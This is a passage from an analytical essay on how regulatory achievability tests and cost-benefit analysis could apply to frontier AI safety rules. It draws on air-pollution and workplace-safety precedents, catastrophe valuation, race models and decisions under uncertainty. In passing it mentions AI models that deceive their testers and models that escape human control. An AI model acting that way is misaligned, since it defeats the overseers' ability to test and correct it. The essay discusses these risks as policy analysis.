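Congress adopted an achievability test for toxic air pollution in 1990. The Clean Air Act had previously required EPA to set limits according to each pollutant's health risk, and in 20 years EPA had regulated only seven pollutants. The amended act listed 189. For an existing source, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12% of similar sources, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. A new source must match the best-controlled similar source.

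Lawyers call this minimum the floor. EPA may not weaken it because of cost, but the agency does consider cost when deciding whether to set a stricter limit. Suppose that 100 factories emit a pollutant and the cleanest 12 emit an average of 4 tons a year. The other 88 have to cut their emissions to 4 tons, whatever the cost, and EPA can then ask whether all of them could afford to reach 3.

With a floor of this kind, the regulator doesn't have to argue about whether a method works, because a firm is already using it. But the floor reflects only what firms have done so far, so it will be too low if the whole industry is careless. Congress therefore added a second stage, in which EPA must examine the residual risk within eight years of setting a limit and tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety.

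### Forcing new technology

A legislature can also require something that no firm has yet done. In the 1970 Clean Air Act, for example, Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% by the 1976 model year. No production car came close to meeting these limits. The manufacturers said they could not do it in time, but they faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car they sold that failed.

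The law let EPA grant a one-year extension if the technology was not available. EPA refused one in 1972, and the manufacturers sued. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court told the agency to reconsider, partly because wrongly refusing an extension might stop a major manufacturer from selling cars, while granting an unnecessary one would only make the air somewhat dirtier for a year. EPA then granted the extension but set interim limits strict enough that manufacturers put catalytic converters in most 1975 cars.

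Congress postponed the final limits twice more. New cars had to meet the hydrocarbon target from 1980 and the carbon monoxide target from 1981. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide target, and cars did not have to meet the original figure until the 1990s. The law brought a new technology into use far sooner than manufacturers would have chosen, but manufacturers missed every original deadline. Everyone involved knew that the government could not credibly threaten to close the car industry.

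Regulators of car emissions had two advantages that an AI regulator might not have. Engineers had already built catalytic converters, so the remaining problem was to make them durable and cheap. Anyone with the right equipment could also measure a car's exhaust and see whether it passed.

### Forecasts of ruin

Any achievability test relies on forecasts of what compliance will cost, and most of the information comes from the companies that would have to pay. Their forecasts have sometimes been very wrong. In 1974 OSHA cut the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1, after workers at a factory in Kentucky died of a rare liver cancer. The industry said it could not meet the new limit, and a study it commissioned predicted losses of $65 billion or more and about 2 million jobs. Manufacturers complied within a few years, partly by recovering gas they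 had let escape, and production kept growing. Compliance cost about a quarter of the roughly $1 billion that OSHA's own consultants had expected.

Vinyl chloride is a famous case because it was so extreme. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000) compares cost forecasts made before 28 rules took effect with later estimates of the actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 of the rules and too low for only three. However, for the EPA and OSHA rules, the forecast cost per unit of pollution removed was too low about as often as it was too high. Many totals came in under the forecast partly because the rules removed less pollution than expected, either because firms had less to remove or because some did not fully comply.

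Studies like this also cover only the rules that governments adopted. Nobody can check the forecasts for limits that an agency dropped as unachievable, and some of those forecasts may have been right. Still, the evidence justifies some skepticism when an industry says a requirement will destroy it. Driesen adds that companies predict job losses all the time and the losses rarely appear. A frontier developer's claim that it could not survive a three-month delay would deserve the same skepticism.

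A regulator cannot determine from any of this whether an unsolved technical problem has a solution. The plastics manufacturers had to contain a gas, and chemical engineers already knew a lot about how to do that.

### The attack on the test

Masur and Posner (2010) argue in *Against Feasibility Analysis* that governments should not use the test at all. Their main objection is that it bases a rule's strictness on how much money an industry has instead of how much good the rule would do. Suppose two industries expose their workers to the same danger, but one has revenue of $10 billion and the other $100 million. OSHA's 1% screen would readily pass a rule costing the first industry $100 million, but only $1 million for the second. A rich industry may therefore have to spend large sums to remove a tiny risk, while a poor one may be allowed to continue practices that kill people because it cannot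 afford to change them.

Masur and Posner also object to plant closures as a measure of harm. A company may close a plant and move the workers to another, or it may dismiss workers and keep the plant open. Job losses are usually temporary, and the test leaves out what consumers lose when prices rise. They add that an agency can change the result by redefining the industry, which it can subdivide almost indefinitely. The result can also depend on timing, because an industry that has just paid for one rule may be unable to afford the next. Finally, they say courts demand so much evidence that agencies rarely force new technology, which leaves a choice between existing safeguards and a ban.

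Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, is the test's main defender. He replies that Masur and Posner assume what they need to prove. They call a rule too strict when its costs exceed its benefits, so a different test will get some cases "wrong". His own argument is about who bears the cost. Suppose a $10 million safeguard would save one worker from a painful death by cancer. If the industry sells a million televisions, it can add $10 to the price of each one, and hardly anybody will be meaningfully worse off. If the same $10 million would close factories and put 10,000 people out of work, the decision is much harder, but an ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats the two cases alike.

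He therefore thinks regulators should ignore thinly spread costs and stop only when costs become concentrated, which in industry usually means widespread closures. He cites research finding that losing a job makes people less happy even after they find another one, and federal figures in which plant closures account for 43% to 49% of job losses among long-serving workers.

In response to the practical complaints, he argues that a cost-benefit test has the same faults. Its result also depends on how the industry is defined. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down EPA's ban on asbestos. According to the court's opinion, the ban cost about $2 million to $4 million per life saved across all asbestos products, but $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe alone.

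### Which points survive

Driesen is right that the words "too strict" prove nothing by themselves, but one can restate the complaint about rich and poor industries without assuming a cost-benefit test. A worker in a poor industry can reasonably ask why she should accept more danger than somebody doing similar work elsewhere, and her employer's finances do little to justify it. Driesen largely concedes this. He grants that the test may leave very harmful substances under-regulated, says that Congress can impose stricter rules on particular ones, and gives the test only "two cheers". He also suggests that when one polluting industry cannot afford to do more, regulators can often compensate by demanding more of the others. That works for smog because it has many sources, but it would not work if one poorly protected AI model could cause the whole disaster.

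Waisman's defense against the charge of overregulation is good when the cost to each person really is small, as in his example of the chromium rule. Lowering the exposure limit from 10 micrograms to 5 cost an extra $112 million, probably less than $100 per consumer who paid for it. It cut each worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from about 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521, a reduction Waisman values at more than $4,000 per worker. He thinks fairness justifies the rule even on the assumptions under which it lowers total welfare.

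But Driesen goes too far in saying that dispersed costs deserve no weight. As Waisman points out, a dollar lost by each of 100,000 people is still $100,000, and anyone who cares about total welfare has to count it. Some dispersed costs are also large for the people who bear them. If a safety rule delays an AI system that would have found a cure, the loss is concentrated on the patients who die waiting. By Driesen's own reasoning, that loss should count as much as a cancer caused by chromium. His argument supports making developers pay for expensive security much better than it supports delaying AI systems for everyone.

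Plant closure is an imperfect measure even in manufacturing, because nobody has settled how many closures are too many. EPA once chose a rule that would have closed two of 158 paper mills over stricter rules that would have closed four and nine. Driesen admits that this took judgment, though a legislature could, as he suggests, fix a percentage in advance. The measure fits AI much less well because the employees of a failed frontier developer would mostly find other work quickly, so the hardship that Driesen wants to prevent is a weak reason to protect the company.

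His best point is the practical one that a cost-benefit test can fail to produce an answer when the benefits are very uncertain, as the chromium estimates show. The benefits of AI safeguards are far more uncertain than those of cleaner air in a factory. Whether the achievability test would produce a good answer for AI depends on how a regulator handles three things OSHA seldom has to worry about.

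### The test applied to frontier AI

One choice is how to define the industry. A regulator could include every company that trains AI models, only the few at the frontier, or the larger technology companies that own some of these developers. If a frontier developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, the disconnected network in the earlier example, at $200 million, would cost exactly 1% of that. For a rival with revenue of $2 billion, it would cost 10%, far above OSHA's screen. If the rival made a loss, the regulator could not apply the threshold of 10% of profits.

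With so few developers at the frontier, the rival's failure could itself count as a change in competitive structure, and the weakest developer might set the limit for everyone, as the electroplaters did. A regulator could try to prevent this by attaching the requirement to the model instead of the company. A developer that could not afford to protect a very dangerous model could still train and sell less dangerous ones, so it would lose its place at the frontier but might well survive. Companies would object that their investors paid for a place at the frontier, and a court would have to decide whether training the most capable models is a separate industry.

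The technical half of the test also needs changing. A requirement passes if the typical firm can comply with it in most of its operations. That is sensible for air pollution, because workers in the remaining operations can wear respirators. But a thief needs only one unprotected system to steal a model's weights, so a developer that protects 90% of the systems that hold them may have achieved very little.

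A best-performer rule would avoid some of these problems, and regulators could apply it quickly. But the Clean Air Act's formula doesn't work with so few firms. When there are fewer than 30 sources, EPA averages the best five, which might be the entire industry at the AI frontier. The rule for new sources, which uses the single best performer, would suit AI better, though someone would still have to decide which developer is best. Factories can be ranked by tons of pollution, but there is no common unit for comparing a developer that has the strongest security with one that does the most careful testing. A regulator could take the best practice in each area, but developers might not be able to follow all of them at once.

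The best practice may also fall short of what safety requires. In 2024, when RAND still considered level 5 security unachievable, copying the leader would have left every model exposed to the most capable states. The break-in at Hugging Face gives little reassurance about the industry's best practice in keeping models contained. A best-performer rule would mostly help with developers that lag behind. A leading developer that invents an expensive safeguard may welcome a rule that forces its rivals to buy it, but another may decide not to invent one because the law would never let it stop using the safeguard.

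The test is least clear where no known technique works. OSHA can set a standard that nobody has met, but it must show that someone has at least conceived a method likely to meet it. Much of level 5 security would probably satisfy that condition, since it is mainly a matter of expense, inconvenience and time. Researchers have also proposed ways to control a model that can deceive its testers, but a regulator might be unable to show that any of them is likely to work by a particular date. A requirement to prevent such deception would then be unachievable, and the developer would have to do only what current methods allow. European law raises a similar problem where it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible".

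The less anyone knows about how to make a model safe, the less an achievability test can require, which is the reverse of what many people would expect from a strict standard. Waisman defends the industry's survival as an upper limit on regulation, but only if the activity is still good for society overall once firms have done everything feasible. Few people would dispute that lead smelting and electroplating meet this condition, but the two sides disagree about whether the most capable AI models do, and a regulator cannot settle that question with an achievability test.

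A legislature could try to force developers to invent better controls, as Congress did with carmakers and exhaust emissions, by announcing that they may not train models above a certain capability after 2030 unless they can demonstrate control over them. It would need a measure of control as objective as an exhaust test, and none exists yet. It would also need to decide in advance what to do if nobody can comply by the deadline. In the 1970s the government gave carmakers more time because the alternative was a country without new cars. A threat to hold AI developers to the deadline would be easier to believe, because a country without new models could keep using its old ones.

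## Putting a value on preventing a catastrophe

A cost-benefit test, unlike an achievability test, needs a figure for the disaster that the regulator fears. For a single year, the calculation is:

Expected benefit = p × f × L

The expected benefit of a safety measure in a given year is p × f × L, where p is the chance of the catastrophe that year without the measure, f is the fraction of that chance the measure removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. For a measure that works over several years, the analyst discounts each year's benefit and adds up the results. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, a measure that removes a tenth of the risk has an expected benefit of $10 billion a year.

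Errors in the three inputs multiply as well. If the highest plausible value of each input is ten times the lowest, the highest plausible benefit is a thousand times the lowest. With an estimate of $10 billion in the middle of that range, the actual benefit could be anywhere from about $300 million to $300 billion.

### The size of the loss

Once analysts have decided which catastrophe they mean, the loss is usually the easiest part to estimate. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider one that kills at least 5 billion people. They assume that Americans would die at the same rate as everyone else, so at least five-ninths of them, about 183 million, would die. They value each death at $7 million, the bottom of the range the Department of Transportation used in 2021. The total is about $1,300 trillion, more than 40 years of American economic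 output.

Analysts multiply this sum by a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so the method doesn't require anyone to pay the full amount, which nobody could. The method fails when the reduction is large, because a worker who gives up $142 a year to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death can't give up $1.42 million to avoid a 1-in-10 chance.

The estimate depends far more on the choice of catastrophe than on the value of a life. An attack that kills 50 people causes a loss of about $710 million, less than a millionth of the figure above. Ideally, an analyst would estimate a separate probability for each size of disaster and add up the expected losses. Shulman and Thornley count only the largest disasters and only American deaths, and both choices make their estimate of the benefit too low.

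### A package for the United States

Using only methods that American agencies already accept, Shulman and Thornley examined whether the US government should spend more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimated that a ten-year package would cost less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biodefense, including prototype vaccines and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to research on AI safety and governance.

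They judged that the package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. They then assumed that the government pays the full cost up front and receives the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% reduces the benefit to $646 billion, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even under deliberately unfavorable assumptions.

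Their own best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit rises to $8.05 trillion. The larger risk reduction multiplies the benefit by 5, the higher value of life by about 1.7 and the lower discount rate by about 1.5.

The result depends most on the assumption with the least evidence behind it, which is that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. To show that this figure is plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in everything we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand, and they call this a low bar. It may be, but the thought experiment offers no evidence that a skeptical official could check.

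Comparing the reduction with the total risk helps a little. They use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the chance of a global catastrophe from all three sources at about 1.85% per decade. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of that risk to achieve the 0.1-point reduction, which seems modest. A 0.5-point reduction would require removing more than a quarter.

The calculation supports spending on catastrophe prevention in general much more strongly than it supports any particular AI rule. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion, and that money pays for research, which doesn't delay anyone.

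### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, deals with AI alone. People in his model divide their income between consumption and spending that lowers a one-time risk of extinction, which in the main case arrives after ten years. The risk depends on how much they spend:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, x is the amount spent, and α is how quickly spending reduces the risk. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and no amount of money brings it below (1 − φ)δ₀. People should keep spending until the last dollar reduces their enjoyment today by as much as it adds to the expected value of their remaining lives.

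In Jones's main case, the risk of catastrophe is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, about $13,400 a year per American, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

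The answer is large because lives are worth so much compared with annual income. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to somebody whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than the GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones also points to the Covid pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, although he does not claim that this was the right amount.

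He then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Spending can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
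| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people, as many as are alive now, also count | 29.5% |

The share of the risk that money can remove does the most to lower the best amount to spend, and counting future people does the most to raise it. The best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1%, or if spending worked only a fifth as well as in the main case, because even the first dollar would cost more than it gained. Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

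Under Jones's model, society should probably spend a great deal on preventing a catastrophe, but nothing if the spending wouldn't work. Jones has no evidence on how well it would work, and he chose a value in the middle of the range. Gilson (2026) reports him saying that he can't give the exact right number. He also assumes that somebody will develop AI, so his figures don't help a legislator decide whether to halt development.

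### How good the probability estimates are

The estimates of existential risk from AI look fairly consistent at first. Jones cites a survey published in 2024 of more than 2,500 researchers with work in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers also found a median of 5%. Ord estimates 10% over a century, multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put the risk above 10% by 2070. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, and a report that Amodei's figure is 10% to 25%.

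The people giving these estimates are answering different questions. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year, while a 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, so two experts who both say "10%" can imply benefits that differ tenfold. Some estimates cover only extinction, but the 2022 survey also asked about the permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. That need not kill anyone, so an analyst can't work out its cost from the value of a statistical life.

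Agreement among experts is also weak evidence here, because they have read the same arguments and none has seen the event. Shulman and Thornley admit that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the organizers changed the wording slightly. Economists also choose very different probabilities of catastrophe. Jones uses 1% in his main case. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses 75% in one scenario and 25% in another, and he says that these are judgments, not estimates.

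The evidence is better for pandemics, because their yearly risk can be estimated from history. Shulman and Thornley count about one pandemic as bad as Covid per century, which makes the yearly chance about 1%. One estimate put the American cost of Covid at $16 trillion, so a program that removed a fifth of the risk would be worth $32 billion a year, though the one-fifth figure is open to dispute.

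Ziosi and colleagues found little research that tries to measure risk from AI. Developers mostly test what a model can do, and those test scores don't measure the probability of harm. A model might score highly on questions about viruses without making an attack much more likely, if attackers usually fail because they lack equipment.

The most promising work borrows from nuclear engineering, where analysts break an accident into a sequence of events and estimate each one. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a few typical attacks, divide each into steps, establish how often attackers succeed without AI, and use test results to judge how much AI helps at each step. They have done this for nine kinds of cyberattack. The method depends on a record of attacks without AI, which exists for ransomware but not for a model that escapes human control. Without such a record, researchers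 have to ask experts, and Ziosi and colleagues note that few people have studied how reliable their answers are for frontier AI. A cost-benefit test uses risk scores to compare different dangers and allocate money, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty, especially when people use it in these ways.

### Why the effect of a measure is harder to estimate

Surveys and forecasts provide limited evidence about the overall danger, and there is even less evidence on how much a single measure, such as outside audits, would reduce it.

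Regulators will not soon learn from experience whether a rule reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance from 1% to 0.5%. A catastrophe is unlikely in the next ten years with or without the rule, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the rule had worked. Regulators can look at smaller incidents instead, such as thefts of model weights, but they then have to assume that whatever prevents small incidents also prevents large ones.

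The effect of one measure also depends on the others. If a developer already monitors its users closely, training the model to refuse dangerous requests adds less protection than it would alone. An audit helps only if the developer, a regulator or a customer acts on the findings.

Some measures reduce one danger and increase another. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, when it has new opportunities every month to act against its developer's intentions. Slower research doesn't change the danger from training and prolongs the danger from use, although it also gives safety researchers more time. In his model, a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These large reductions follow from assumptions about how well safety research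 works, so a regulator could not cite them as evidence that such research works.

### When development moves elsewhere

A measure can work perfectly for every developer it covers and still do little to reduce the total risk, if dangerous work moves to developers it doesn't cover. Suppose the developers under a rule account for a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, and the rule halves the danger of the work they do under it. If no work moves, the risk falls to 1%. If a quarter of the work moves to a country without the rule and becomes twice as dangerous as before, the work that stays contributes 0.75% and the work that moved contributes 1%. The total is then 1.75%, so three-quarters of the benefit is lost. In this example, the rule increases the total risk if more than a third of the work moves.

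This can happen without companies relocating, because customers, investors or researchers may move to an existing rival. But a model that the rival would have built in the same month anyway belongs in the baseline.

Opponents of regulation often assume that all the AI development it prevents will shift to rivals. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, sums up their argument as "if we don't build it, then they will". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why fear alone would not stop the rivals. A catastrophe that struck everybody would harm a company whether it had raced or held back, so the loss cancels out of the company's decision, and even a worse catastrophe would not discourage it from racing. This reasoning is weaker when there are only a few developers, because one company's restraint might noticeably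 lower the chance of catastrophe.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models the incentives in more detail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely if it succeeds.

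The number of firms affects their results most. With more firms, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. As UChicago Harris (2026) explains, a firm that dropped out would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Below the critical number, more resources can make AGI safer because each firm has enough for both speed and safety, but above it, more resources increase the danger.

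The model doesn't put a dollar value on any rule, but it changes the effects an analyst should expect. A rule that made developers spend heavily on paperwork could increase the danger in an industry with only a few firms, because it would leave them less money for safety. Displacement can also run in reverse. If a firm convincingly commits to moving slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry, so the total reduction in risk is larger than the firm's own. OSHA spared an industry a stricter limit because the limit would have left too few competitors, but for AI the same effect could be a reason to choose the stricter limit. These conclusions are tentative, because firms in the model choose once and never revise their plans, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that consolidation helps in some circumstances.

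*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions how much a country would gain by winning the race. Even if it built the first AGI and kept it under control, it would still face misuse, war and other dangers that don't depend on who builds AGI first. If governments agreed, they would have more reason to accept similar rules, and less AI work would move abroad to avoid them.

How much development moves elsewhere probably also depends on how long a measure lasts. Gan represents a rival as a deadline that lets a developer fall no more than 12 months behind its original schedule. If the leading developers were a year ahead, a 90-day waiting period might cause little displacement, while a two-year halt in one country could give someone else the lead. An analyst therefore also needs to estimate how far ahead the leading developers are.

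### Break-even analysis

When nobody can defend an estimate of how much a measure lowers the risk, an analyst can work out the reduction it would need:

Break-even reduction in probability = cost ÷ loss

In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion after discounting. A package that costs $400 billion therefore breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points, or 1 chance in 1,600 over the decade. That is about a thirtieth of their total risk of 1.85%, so an official can judge whether the package would remove at least that share without knowing its exact effect.

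Break-even analysis can settle the extreme cases. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents only attacks that kill 50 people fails even if it is certain to prevent one every year, because 50 deaths are valued at $710 million. A rule passes if its break-even point is lower than even the skeptics' estimate of what it would achieve. But if informed people think a measure would lower the risk by somewhere between 0.01 and 0.5 points, they can't tell from a break-even point of 0.06 whether to adopt it.

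The method also becomes less useful as the assumed loss grows. With a loss of $1,300 trillion, a $10 billion rule breaks even if it has a 1 in 130,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Almost any safeguard might meet that threshold, and nobody could distinguish one that does from one that has no effect. An advocate who is free to choose the loss can set the break-even point as low as they need.

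Breaking even also doesn't show whether a rule is too strict or not strict enough. To determine that, the analyst has to repeat the calculation for each increase in strictness, using only the cost that increase adds. The calculation must also subtract any risk that the rule moves elsewhere from the reduction in risk.

### Discounting and future generations

If Shulman and Thornley had used a discount rate of 3% instead of 7% and changed nothing else, the benefit would have been about $945 billion instead of $646 billion. That difference is small compared with the effect of the other inputs.

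The value placed on the lives of people not yet born depends mainly on the discount rate. At the current US figure of $14.2 million, a statistical life lost 100 years from now is worth about $740,000 at a 3% rate and about $16,000 at 7%. An analysis that discounts at 7% therefore gives later generations very little weight, even if it includes them.

Taking the discount rate from people's own behavior has another problem. *Strategic Preemption* cites research by Growiec and Prettner, who found that people become more impatient as existential risk rises because they are less sure of having a future. They then invest less in reducing the risk. A high discount rate could therefore be partly a result of the danger, which would make it a poor reason to ignore the danger.

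Jones counts only one group of future people, as large as today's population. He values each member at twice the figure for a living American, because the average American is about 40 and a newborn has a whole life ahead. That triples the value of survival and raises optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Spending less than doubles because each further dollar leaves people with less to live on.

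Some philosophers would go much further and count everyone who might ever live. Shulman and Thornley think a government can't use that argument. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. A government that accepted this might cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and it would soon lose the support of its voters.

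They also argue that the package can be justified without counting the benefits to later generations. About 80% of the life-years it saves belong to Americans alive today, and that benefit alone, worth $517 billion, exceeds the cost. They think governments should pay for further protection of later generations, such as refuges, to the extent that citizens are willing to fund it.

This is a good answer for somebody who has to get a budget through Congress, but it doesn't show how much humanity's survival is worth. Someone who considers extinction uniquely terrible could accept the political argument and still think the estimate far too low. The disagreement matters most for expensive measures. Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test either way, but a long halt that cost living people trillions of dollars in delayed benefits might pass only if the unborn count for a great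 deal.

### Waiting in order to learn

All these calculations treat the probability as fixed on the day of the decision, although people will know more later. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast a society should adopt a new technology when it can learn about the dangers over time. They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

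Suppose using a new model in hospitals would bring $10 billion in benefits a year, but there is a 10% chance it has a flaw that would cause $150 billion in irreversible harm. If a year of study would reveal the flaw, waiting would cost $10 billion and avoid $15 billion in expected harm. If hospitals could undo the harm cheaply, they would have little reason to wait. These figures are invented, but irreversibility matters in the same way in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

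Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the potential damage is large and rises in proportion to the technology's productivity, because the harm it could do is growing too. If the damage stayed the same while the benefits grew, one would expect faster adoption to be better. They also find that companies adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage, and that a single rule for every sector helps but usually doesn't correct this fully. With different rules for each sector, a regulator might allow a model in advertising long before allowing the same model to run a power grid.

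The case for waiting also assumes that society learns without using the technology. Gan describes a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which people learn from adoption and faster adoption is generally better. Frontier AI developers learn in both ways. They can discover some dangerous abilities before release, but other problems appear only after millions of people have used a model. Even learning before release carries some risk, as the break-in at Hugging Face during a test showed.

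## Choosing measures when no probability can be given

A cost-benefit test needs at least a rough probability, and for some dangers nobody can supply one. Economists speak of risk when they can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and of uncertainty when they can list the outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, so uncertainty of this kind is often called Knightian uncertainty. The spin of a roulette wheel is an example of risk. In 1937 John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in 20 years as examples of uncertainty.

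Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes an urn with 250 balls, some blue and some green, in undisclosed proportions. A player can choose whether to draw a ball, winning $1,000 if it is blue and losing $1,000 if it is green. Sunstein then asks whether the chance that AI does horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among these figures.

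Some economists deny that uncertainty of this kind exists. Milton Friedman wrote that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability, because their choices imply one. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, and those probabilities could still be wrong. Sunstein seems right, because a regulator needs to know whether a belief has any basis, and a choice shows only that someone holds it.

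He also thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation. More often the uncertainty is bounded, meaning the probability lies within some range but nobody can say where. The uncertainty about AI is probably bounded too, but the range is very wide. Jones used a 1% risk of catastrophe in his main case, the highest figure attributed to Amodei is 25%, and some skeptics would go far below 1%. The width of the range doesn't matter when every value in it leads to the same decision. Sunstein's example is a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, which a regulator should obviously adopt. The width matters a great deal for a long delay, which could be well justified at one end of the range and a terrible mistake at the other.

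One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result depends on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If someone splits "catastrophe" into "escaped model" and "engineered pandemic", the chance of catastrophe rises to 67% without any new evidence.

### The dismal theorem

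A cost-benefit test can also fail when analysts do have probabilities, if huge disasters are not much rarer than moderate ones. Economists call the extreme end of a probability distribution its tail, and a tail is thick if the probabilities shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse. Suppose that a $1 billion disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and that every disaster ten times as large is a tenth as likely:

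Expected loss = (10% × $1 billion) + (1% × $10 billion) + (0.1% × $100 billion) + … = $100 million + $100 million + $100 million + … = ∞

Every step up in size adds another $100 million, so the expected loss is infinite. Any measure that removes a fixed share of it then passes the test no matter how much it costs, and an analyst can't rank one such measure above another. If each larger disaster were instead a hundredth as likely as the one before, the expected loss would be only about $111 million.

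The economist Martin Weitzman proved a result of this kind in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) and named it the dismal theorem. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so they have to estimate the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average, and allowing for that uncertainty thickens the tail. Standard economic models also assume that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, without limit as they approach having nothing. Together, the thick tail and this assumption imply that society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure a little more for the worst futures. Weitzman knew that real societies would not do this. An analyst can restore a finite answer by capping the loss, but then the answer depends heavily on the cap.

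William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modeling of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be thick enough and people must be averse enough to extreme losses, and many reasonable models lack one or the other. If ruin counted as infinitely bad, society would have to spend nearly everything it has to avoid even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, which no society does for asteroids. He also pointed out that people can learn and change course before the worst happens.

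Nordhaus is right that the loss is not infinite, and this holds for AI too. Human extinction would be an enormous loss, but an analyst who counts the people alive today gets a finite sum. His point about learning is more reassuring for the climate, which changes over decades, than for an AI model that escapes its developer's control, which might leave no time to change course. Weitzman's practical warning also still holds, because a regulator's answer depends mostly on the probabilities of the worst outcomes, for which there is the least evidence. *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) quotes Nordhaus comparing adding carbon dioxide to the air to spinning a roulette wheel every year. Nordhaus recommends paying an insurance premium to avoid that gamble, but admits that it is hard to say how large the premium should be.

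### Maximin

The simplest rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, under which a regulator compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government has to decide what a developer may do with a new model. The model is either safe or dangerous, and all the figures are invented:

| Option | Result if the model is safe | Result if it is dangerous | Expected value if the chance of danger is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
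|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +$100 billion | −$900 billion | +$90 billion | $0 | −$200 billion |
| Release to vetted customers | +$60 billion | −$200 billion | +$57 billion | +$34 billion | −$18 billion |
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

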